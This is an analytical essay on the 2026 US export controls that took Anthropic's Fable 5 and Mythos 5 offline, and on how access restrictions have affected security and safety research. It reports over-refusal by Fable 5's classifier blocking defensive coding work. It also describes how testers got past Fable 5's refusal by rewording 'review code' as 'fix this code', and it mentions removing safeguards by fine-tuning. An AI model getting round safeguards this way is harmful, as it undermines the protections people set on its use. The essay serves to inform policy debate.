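On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also contacted the government. At 1pm the next day, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models and described the problem only as a threat to national security. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21pm Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have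 access, including foreign employees of Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, and by about 10pm Fable 5 was offline everywhere.

The two sides disagree about those hours. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a White House official said the government had begged Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. FOX Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls* cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had received no details and never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also says the government had approved Fable 5's release.

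The department eased the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, noted that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

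### Whether remote use is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. The Commerce Department had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world, as Lutnick's did.

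Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an expert told Reuters the department had never used it before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had some basis in the public record. But the first power, which concerns countries such as China and Russia, is an awkward basis for a rule that also covers Canadians.

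It is also unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein considers whether it would be the model's weights, its answers, or access to the running model.

Export law applies most naturally to model weights, but customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. The company might have needed some of those employees to fix the safeguards.

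A model's answers could also count as technology, which export law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for using a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone make.

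The widest reading treats access to the model as an export, and it has the least support in earlier practice. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using rented computing or remote software was not an export. The House's January bill on remote access suggests that its members thought BIS needed new powers. When the foreign national is inside the United States, the legal test is whether the company has "released" technology to that person. BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes.

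The government's best answer is that distillation makes access look like a slow transfer of the technology. The essay replies with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, but the law does not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The analogy is reasonable, though it is weaker if distillation is as common as American agencies alleged in September.

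Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued over the order on 23 June. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to set the order aside and called the harm to its business "existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law that underlies many American sanctions. It also argued that the models were informational materials, which the emergency law protects from such controls. That last argument mattered less because Lutnick had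 not relied on the emergency law.

Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, noted in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. As a result, no court ruled on whether using a model remotely is an export.

### Uplift and ordinary defensive work

The government's best case rests partly on Anthropic's own description of its technology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 contains the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. Anthropic had said that nobody could yet make such safeguards perfect and that someone would probably find a way to defeat them broadly. An official who hears of one bypass can reasonably suspect others,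 and cannot undo an attack if that suspicion proves right. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds this case persuasive and describes the order as a conservative decision to stop the exports first and settle the technical dispute later.

Officials had other reasons for alarm. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an exercise, according to a post quoted in *The Once and Future Fable 4*. *The Once and Future Fable 4* cautions against reading too much into the story, because American agencies employ teams to attack such systems. Judging how much Mythos added would require knowing how quickly those teams get in.

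Anthropic objected that the bypass had produced routine defensive work. The company tested other models against Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how someone could exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

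Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so outside opinion matters. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department, read the research at Anthropic's request. She concluded in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the research showed a model helping to find, fix and test flaws, as defenders do every day, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* that Fable 5 could show that a flaw was exploitable, which helps attackers and defenders alike, but that only the Mythos models could turn that demonstration into a complete automated attack.

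The available evidence suggests that the reported output gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Administration officials contradicted this when they told FOX Business that the bypass had opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, but they did not support the claim in public. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The evidence does not show how much a more serious bypass would have given attackers, which was a better reason for concern.

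### Who the order kept out

The order used nationality as a substitute for intent. If Anthropic had been able to carry it out as Lutnick wrote it, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian programmer who wrote software for lawyers could not. The government did not have to prove that most foreigners were dangerous, because it wanted to reach a few intelligence officers who would not identify themselves. But Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so the order mainly extended the block to people in friendly ones.

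The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the order could not have kept foreigners out while letting Americans in. It said that export controls rely on physical goods that inspectors can count and trace, whereas a customer can open an AI account with little more than an email address. A virtual private network disguises a user's location, and the order did not stop an American from passing the model's answers to someone abroad. These points are true of a selective rule but less true of the shutdown that followed, because Anthropic ran both models on its own systems and could cut off everyone, which no government could have done with Pretty Good Privacy.

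The shutdown still could not keep similar abilities from attackers, who could use the other models that found the same flaws, some of them Chinese. The government gained 18 days, during which Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic might have done this without an order, and says it never refused to, but officials believe it would not have acted without pressure.

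### The cost to defenders

By Sunday 14 June, more than 40 security specialists had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories the next day, and SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* later reported more than 100. The signatories included executives and researchers from Nvidia, Adobe and Sophos. The letter said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Moussouris had spent years renegotiating the 2013 international controls on hacking tools, whose wording accidentally covered defensive work, and she saw the same mistake in the order.

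The signatories' experience gives their opinion weight, but most of them had not read Amazon's research. Their two arguments were also hard to reconcile, because if GPT-5.5 and older Claude models could do the same work as Fable 5, defenders who lost Fable 5 could use those models instead. The larger loss was Mythos 5, which could do things the others could not. The order took it from the vetted partners that Anthropic had chosen because an attack on their software could be catastrophic, even though the reported problem was with Fable 5's safeguards.

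Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio is 1 for a complete shutdown, which stops all misuse of a model and all legitimate use. The order was therefore worthwhile only if the misuse would have done more harm than the model's entire value to honest customers over the same period. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few businesses can have depended on it, and officials could fairly say that a recall would never be less disruptive. But they did not know how long the controls would last, and their letter gave no end date.

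The order caused problems beyond lost subscriptions. It was meant to improve security, but it interrupted an ally's safety tests when Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models it was evaluating. Some European politicians called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did, a problem that continued after 30 June.

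### Suspicion of political leverage

Many people suspected that the order was also about an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared the company a supply chain risk. After the June order Hegseth wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out.

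Officials also called Anthropic itself a bad actor, a term they usually reserve for its worst customers. "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor," one told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026), adding that people who had wanted to give it a chance now doubted their decision. Some weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had let a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had ended its access without needing a threat. If the White House account is right, officials had a legitimate reason to doubt the company's judgement about its partners.

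The government did not restrict comparable models, and R Street took this as a sign that officials had singled out a company they disliked. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. That answers R Street's criticism if the government feared the underlying model, but not if it feared the output in Amazon's report, because other models could reproduce that output.

On 27 August a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the measures of February and March were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures, as the government's entire rationale. The case did not concern the export order, which a different department issued. But the ruling makes the suspicion harder to dismiss,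 because the same administration had recently used national security to justify punishing the same company.

There is also evidence against the suspicion. The warning came from Amazon, which had a financial stake in Anthropic's success. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote that officials had acted reluctantly and that the Pentagon dispute was not the cause. The controls ended after 18 days. None of the conditions Reuters reported involved surveillance or weapons, though at least one probably would have if the administration had been using the order as leverage in the Pentagon dispute.

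Distrust probably made officials act faster and more harshly, while their worry about hacking was real. Reece (2026) made a similar guess a day after Sacks's post. According to Axios, someone familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be a change of attitude, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Even if nobody wanted revenge, this is a poor standard for deciding who may use a model, because a company cannot know in advance whether it has met that standard.

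Congress had trouble learning what the standard was. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to Lutnick asking for his evidence, his criteria for lifting the controls, and whether other models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks, which he said was the job of another part of the Commerce Department.

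### Release to approved partners

In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos on its own initiative, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 in 2019. After the June order, the government had more influence over who got access. On 26 June, the day Lutnick approved a list of organisations for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, after telling officials who the partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite "optimal". The treatment of OpenAI suggests that the government's policy extended beyond Anthropic, although it came two weeks after the order and did not involve a shutdown.

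The executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary arrangement, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. R Street considered such pressure effectively a mandatory approval system, ten days after the president had ruled one out. Supporters could answer that an entirely voluntary system gives careless developers no reason to take part.

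Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, time to test their safeguards before release, and a share of its computing power for security research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it also began to draft a scale for judging how serious a bypass is:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
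- how little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

The item on existing tools measures uplift, and Anthropic's findings suggest that the June bypass would have scored low on it. Officials might have scored it differently, but they would have had to explain why. The scale's weakness is that companies that sell models are writing a test that could lead them to withdraw one.

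Limited release also gives those companies more to do. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that governments are moving from controlling things to controlling who may use a capability, which turns developers into gatekeepers who must watch customers and judge their intentions. Anthropic wanted Congress to write the rules for this into law and apply them equally to all leading developers. Kessler expected the government to issue more rules on releases, but told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

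## Whether access restrictions come at the expense of safety research

The June 2026 order cut security researchers off from two models completely. Most access restrictions are milder and let researchers keep working if they have a permit, a lawyer or a company's goodwill. Whether these restrictions come at the expense of safety research depends partly on how much such requirements slow researchers down.

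Critics say that access restrictions hinder research by making it slower, more expensive or legally risky, and that they divert money and attention from work that would make the technology safer. Restrictions have clearly hindered research in several fields, although the damage varied greatly with how officials wrote the rules. There is much less evidence of diversion, and fear of bad actors has often brought researchers more money.

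### Reviewing cryptography papers before publication

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) scheduled a symposium on new methods of encryption. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that the speakers and the institute might face prosecution under the arms export law. He gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the IEEE went ahead, and that professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them legally. The NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

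The government formally ordered other researchers to keep their work secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office threatened him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked to anyone but federal agents. The office gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order over a cheap voice scrambler. The government lifted both orders in 1978 after public protests.

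The NSA also tried to influence who paid for the research. In 1980 its director wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. They were two of the three inventors of RSA, a method that later helped secure payments on the web. The agency thought publishing their likely results would seriously harm national security, and offered to discuss funding the work itself. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), it also offered to take over all unclassified cryptography funding, which would have let it review every proposal to see if it should be secret. The White House decided that both agencies should keep funding the field, and the NSF gave both men grants.

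A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer looked for a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed that researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases by mutual agreement. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that voluntary review would become compulsory. This had not happened by 1996, when the National Research Council found that the NSA had asked for few changes and that there seemed to be no long-term chilling effect on research.

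This was a light restriction, partly because researchers and universities had resisted heavier ones. It also suited cryptography because the field was unusually small. By Wallerstein's count, a few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year, and a single agency had the expertise to judge them. He thought officials would find it far harder to assess individual papers in other sciences. Even in cryptography, the NSA worried that a researcher with a real breakthrough might publish without asking.

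### The ban on breaking digital locks

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 was aimed at people who illegally copy music, films and software. Section 1201 of the act generally prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Because software is copyrighted, a researcher who bypasses such a measure to look for security flaws may break the same law as a pirate.

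In 2001 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, withdrew a paper on weaknesses in a music protection system after a recording industry lawyer warned his team of possible legal action. They presented it a few months later, after going to court, and the industry said it had never intended to sue. In 2005 Alex Halderman, one of Felten's graduate students, found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music CDs made customers' computers vulnerable to attack. He waited several weeks to publish while he consulted lawyers, which left those customers at risk in the meantime.

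Congress foresaw that the ban might obstruct lawful work, so it allowed the Librarian of Congress to grant exemptions that last three years (Federal Register, 2024). Applicants must show that the ban is more likely than not to interfere with a lawful use. The librarian did not grant a broad exemption for good-faith security research until 2015, 17 years after the law passed.

Security researchers still have to ask for their exemption again every three years. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office announced on 28 October 2026 that it intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices. The renewals would run until October 2030. The restrictions now hinder security research much less than they did in 2001, but researchers had to work without a broad exemption for many years.

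### Controls on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 controls on hacking tools were meant to protect dissidents. During the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, it became clear that repressive governments were spying on activists with software from Western companies. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, explains that Britain and France then persuaded the other members to control systems that create, deliver or operate "intrusion software". The term covers software that evades or defeats a computer's defences to take data or run someone else's instructions. The members also controlled the technology for developing such software.

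A researcher who wants to prove that a flaw is real often writes the same kind of code as a spy. Sending that code to a foreign manufacturer so that it can fix the flaw might count as exporting controlled technology. In 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafted a rule that was broader than the Wassenaar text and could have required a licence to share attack code with a foreign national, even inside the United States. Security companies and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected, and BIS withdrew the draft.

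Other countries had already put the controls into effect. Threatpost reported in 2015 that HP had pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan because of Japan's version of the rules. HP bought the flaws that competitors demonstrated at these contests and immediately passed the details to the makers of the affected products. It saw no way to get export licences that quickly. HP had reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal fees, though it would not confirm the figure. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said the money should have gone towards fixing bugs and more research. HP still planned to take part in the next contest in Canada, where the rules were clearer, so the wording of the Japanese rules seems to have caused much of the problem.

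American negotiators failed to narrow the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017, when members exempted technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. Katie Moussouris, a technical expert in the negotiations who later criticised the Fable 5 order, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that the old wording could have delayed the response to an attack such as WannaCry for days or weeks. But she gave no example of a response that licensing had delayed, even though every member except the United States had already adopted the controls when WannaCry struck in May 2017.

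The American rule that followed depends more on who receives a tool and why. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explains that exporters can send controlled hacking tools to private customers in most countries without a licence. Private customers in countries such as China and Russia generally qualify for this exemption only if they are fixing a vulnerability or responding to an attack. Exports to government customers in countries of concern usually require a licence. The exemption does not apply if the exporter knows that someone will use the tool to break into a system without its owner's permission. This approach is reasonable, but it took about eight years to reach.

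### Rules on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier, using faked letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. No law stopped him from acquiring the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty only to wire fraud. Congress responded with rules on the transfer of "select agents", listed microbes and toxins that terrorists might use. After anthrax spores sent by post killed five people in 2001, Congress added registration of laboratories, background checks and security requirements.

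A study led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University (Dias et al., 2010) measured research output afterwards by counting the papers published per million dollars of American funding. It compared anthrax and Ebola, which are on the list, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not. The first two columns below show the figures reported by CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre, in its *News Scan* (2010). The last column shows the resulting increase in the cost of a paper.

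| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (not restricted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Papers on *Klebsiella*, which the rules did not cover, also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. If general factors had raised the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers by the same proportion as *Klebsiella* papers, increases of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola would remain.

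Even these adjusted figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, points out that Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Studies that infect monkeys in high-containment laboratories cost far more than work with bacteria in a dish, and the *Klebsiella* comparison does not correct for a shift towards such studies. The objection is sound, although Morse had an interest in defending the rules. He worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps to enforce them, and had co-chaired the committee that designed the first version.

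Researchers' accounts suggest that the rules slow research and divert money from it. Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, reports that some told Casman their work took twice as long because of the paperwork, and that research money was being spent on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that in 1998 it had taken her about a month to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even the lower-security laboratory where they trained, partly because of the Army's additional rules. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for security upgrades. Yet in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

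Research on anthrax and Ebola also grew after 2002, with more papers each year and more new authors and institutions, although many newcomers soon left. Congress had greatly increased funding because it feared the same attackers that the rules were meant to stop. That money paid for more papers, even though the rules made each one more expensive.

What the rules prevented is hard to know. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories sent the government 727 reports of losses and releases and none of theft, which could mean that the rules deterred thieves or that there were few to deter. Investigators concluded that the 2001 anthrax spores had probably come from a federal laboratory, so the greatest known danger had come from someone inside the system. Of the 727 reports, 639 concerned releases, which are a laboratory safety problem whether or not anyone means harm.

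Germany dealt with the same threat differently. Jonathan Tucker, an expert on biological weapons whom Morse cites, found that American officials treated bioterrorism as a security problem and restricted access to biological agents they listed as likely weapons. German officials saw it mainly as part of the problem of infectious disease. They relied on general laws for the safe handling of pathogens, which go back to 1900 and require researchers to be qualified and licensed. This is some of the better evidence that how officials describe a threat can influence their response. But in 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people in the United States, while Germany had only hoaxes, and a real attack might have changed German policy too.

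### Outside researchers and AI companies

Most access restrictions on AI researchers come from companies. Someone who wants to test a closed model needs an account, and the company's terms usually forbid users to provoke the behaviour that a safety test looks for. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. One co-author, the film artist Reid Southen, had lost accounts on the image generator Midjourney after his tests, which could embarrass the company but endangered nobody, showed that the generator reproduced scenes from copyrighted films.

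Longpre and colleagues report that this uncertainty leads some researchers to wait and see what happens to others before starting a project, or to choose tamer subjects. Others tell only friends about serious flaws they find, so the public learns of them late or not at all. These observations come from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, so they show that this happens but not how often. Plenty of testing went ahead anyway. Outside researchers found, for example, that some models were easier to manipulate in languages with less training data, and that customers could remove a model's safeguards by training it further through the company's own service.

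The paper proposes that AI companies make two promises, which it calls a safe harbour. They would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's policy for reporting flaws, and they would not close those researchers' accounts. To stop criminals from taking advantage, companies could let universities or non-profit groups approve researchers, or could set up a proper appeal for anyone they suspend. Neither option would require companies to remove a model's safeguards.

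A criminal might pose as a researcher, as Harris did with his faked letterhead. A university could check its own staff more carefully than a supplier reading a fax, but this would do little for someone like Southen, who belonged to no university. An appeals process would help him more. Companies already run their own access programmes, but Longpre and colleagues say that applicants without connections may never hear back. The few evaluators who now work inside AI companies have much better access, but the companies chose them.

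Changing the law would solve only part of the problem. In 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, advised against it because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, not from the ban. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the applicants had too little evidence that the ban deterred testing.

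The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* found some good news in the refusal, because the Copyright Office said the ban does not cover common techniques such as writing prompts that get past a model's safeguards or opening a new account after a suspension. Researchers could still face claims under other laws or for breach of contract. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, but it is unclear whether this protects someone who tests a model for bias or sexual images.

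### Fable 5's safeguards and defensive work

Security specialists who use AI to repair software complained about refusals even when their accounts were safe. *Security Experts Discuss the Claude Fable 5 Launch* (Alger, 2026) notes that Anthropic passed some requests from Fable 5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. The experiment that led to the June order shows how hard it is to decide which requests to pass on. According to Luta Security, Fable 5 refused when the testers asked it to review code for security issues, but it did the work when they asked it to "fix this code". With several manual steps, the testers then turned the result into scripts that tested the repairs.

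Moussouris had warned that blocking such requests would weaken the model for defenders, and the extra refusals from Anthropic's new classifier partly support her warning. In a 2 July post listed in Luta Security's *Insights*, she wrote that the restored Fable 5 was still slowing defenders down, while Chinese developers had kept up their pace. Her complaint doesn't show how much slower defenders became, and the same safeguards presumably slowed some attackers.

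The open letter that security leaders signed in June also described Fable 5's protections as "aggressive". According to SC Media, Zack Korman, co-founder of the security company Embroidery, criticised the letter, pointing out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. An ordinary defender therefore lost the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a blog post by the software company Box, advised customers to send security work straight to Opus 4.8 so that Fable 5 would not switch models halfway through a task.

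For research on AI itself, switching a user to another model without saying so is worse than refusing the request. When Fable 5 launched, users were told when Opus 4.8 answered in its place, except in cases of suspected distillation. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that AI researchers were dismayed, and that Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible on 11 June, two days after the launch. A scientist who ran an experiment in those two days might have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5, while someone distilling the model would only have collected worse training data.

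### Whether restriction takes money from defence

The 29 June 2026 article from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, makes the clearest case that restrictions divert resources. It argues that Mythos is very good at finding flaws, but organisations already struggle to fix the ones they know about. Other developers will soon have equally capable models, so restricting Mythos gains a short time at most. If officials and companies spend that time on export controls and limited releases, they will be no better prepared for the next such model. The article accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

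The article's evidence about funding is that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, while it was tightening control over AI models. The cut would seriously hurt the kind of work the article recommends, and CISA had already lost about a third of its staff during 2025.

Access restrictions probably did not cause the proposed cut to CISA, which received about $2.9 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. The cut is more than three times the $191 million Congress gave BIS that year, so officials could not have needed most of it for export controls. The administration also had another reason for the cut, because it had accused CISA of censorship over its work on election misinformation.

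Both budgets are imprecise measures here, because BIS licenses many goods besides chips and CISA does much more than help people patch software. Public funding for AI safety research was much smaller than either. Congress allowed the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in 2024, and the British institute's fund for research on misaligned systems was £15 million. Cancelling every American export control would have freed enough money to increase these sums many times over, but nothing suggests that Congress would have spent it on safety research.

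Public budgets also leave out most of what restriction costs, because others pay for it. HP paid its own lawyers, laboratories paid for their own guards, and AI companies pay for their own classifiers. The scarcest resource may be the time of people who understand the technology. Moussouris and other experts spent from mid-2016 to the end of 2017 getting defensive work exempted from the intrusion-software controls, time they could have spent securing software. The diversion argument is most plausible when it concerns experts' time, and testing it would require comparing how they spent their time before and after a restriction.

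Restricting access doesn't necessarily take attention away from safety research, however. Within a few weeks, alarm about Mythos led to both limits on access and a federal clearinghouse, which the White House created in July. The clearinghouse was meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and decide which to fix first, though in Luta Security's *Insights*, Moussouris questioned whether it would correct the failures that recent incidents had exposed.

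### What fear of misuse pays for

Warnings about bad actors have often led to more funding for research. The NSA, which had tried to control academic cryptography, began awarding grants for unclassified research, the first in the 1982 fiscal year. Anthrax researchers received far more money after 2001. In AI, concern about weapons and hacking has led to funding for trials with novices, much of the testing at government institutes, and companies' work on safeguards. Most of these projects would have had a weaker case for public money if nobody had feared an attack.

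Safety funding justified by the bad-actor argument tends to go to research on malicious users. Testing whether a chatbot helps people grow a virus is of little use for judging whether a benefits system treats applicants fairly, or whether a model behaves well only when it is being watched. The change of emphasis at the American and British AI institutes in 2025 fits this pattern, although the British institute kept working on misaligned systems. The bad-actor argument probably affects which safety research gets funded more than it affects the total amount of funding.

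Engineers who build a classifier to block requests for hacking tools may count their work as safety research, but a security specialist whose request the classifier refuses experiences it as a restriction. Counting it as restriction seems more accurate, since it works mainly by limiting what users can get. An AI company that reports spending more on safety may therefore be spending more on restriction, and anyone comparing its spending on research and restriction would need to know how it divides its budget.

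Limited release can also give defenders a head start, which was the aim of Project Glasswing. Box reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single release, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had caught, and that the internet company Cloudflare found around 2,000 bugs. The June order interrupted Glasswing's plan, which combined restricted access with defensive work, and had no similar plan of its own.

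The head start is useful only where someone fixes the flaws. Mozilla has paid engineers who can fix hundreds of them and send the new version to its users automatically. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, and the Stimson Center warns that the people who patch software often cannot keep up with the reports they already receive. An extra thousand reports may do little for security until someone pays for the repairs.

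## What the argument implies for open-weight models

Project Glasswing's head start lasts only until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can download. Most access restrictions on AI rely on a company that can turn customers away, and no company can do that once the weights are published.

### What developers give up and users gain

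A developer that publishes its weights can no longer monitor users or recall the model, and users can train its safeguards away. When Anthropic learned of the bypass of Fable 5 in June, it could respond with a new classifier because every request passed through its own systems. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, concludes that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a lasting and irreversible risk of misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that current regulation is not equipped for this.

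Open weights also have large benefits. Some safety research requires them, including part of the British institute's own work on understanding how models work internally. A researcher with a downloaded copy does not need an account that a company could suspend. Businesses can keep their data on their own computers, adapt the model to their work and pay only for computing. Small companies can build products without training a model from scratch. The supplier also cannot withdraw a model that customers have already downloaded, the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June.

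The same qualities, including the low price, also help attackers. UK AISI estimates that one long simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so many users rent time from a hosting company, which can still watch for abuse. This allows some control over petty criminals but hardly any over states.

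### American policy before 2026

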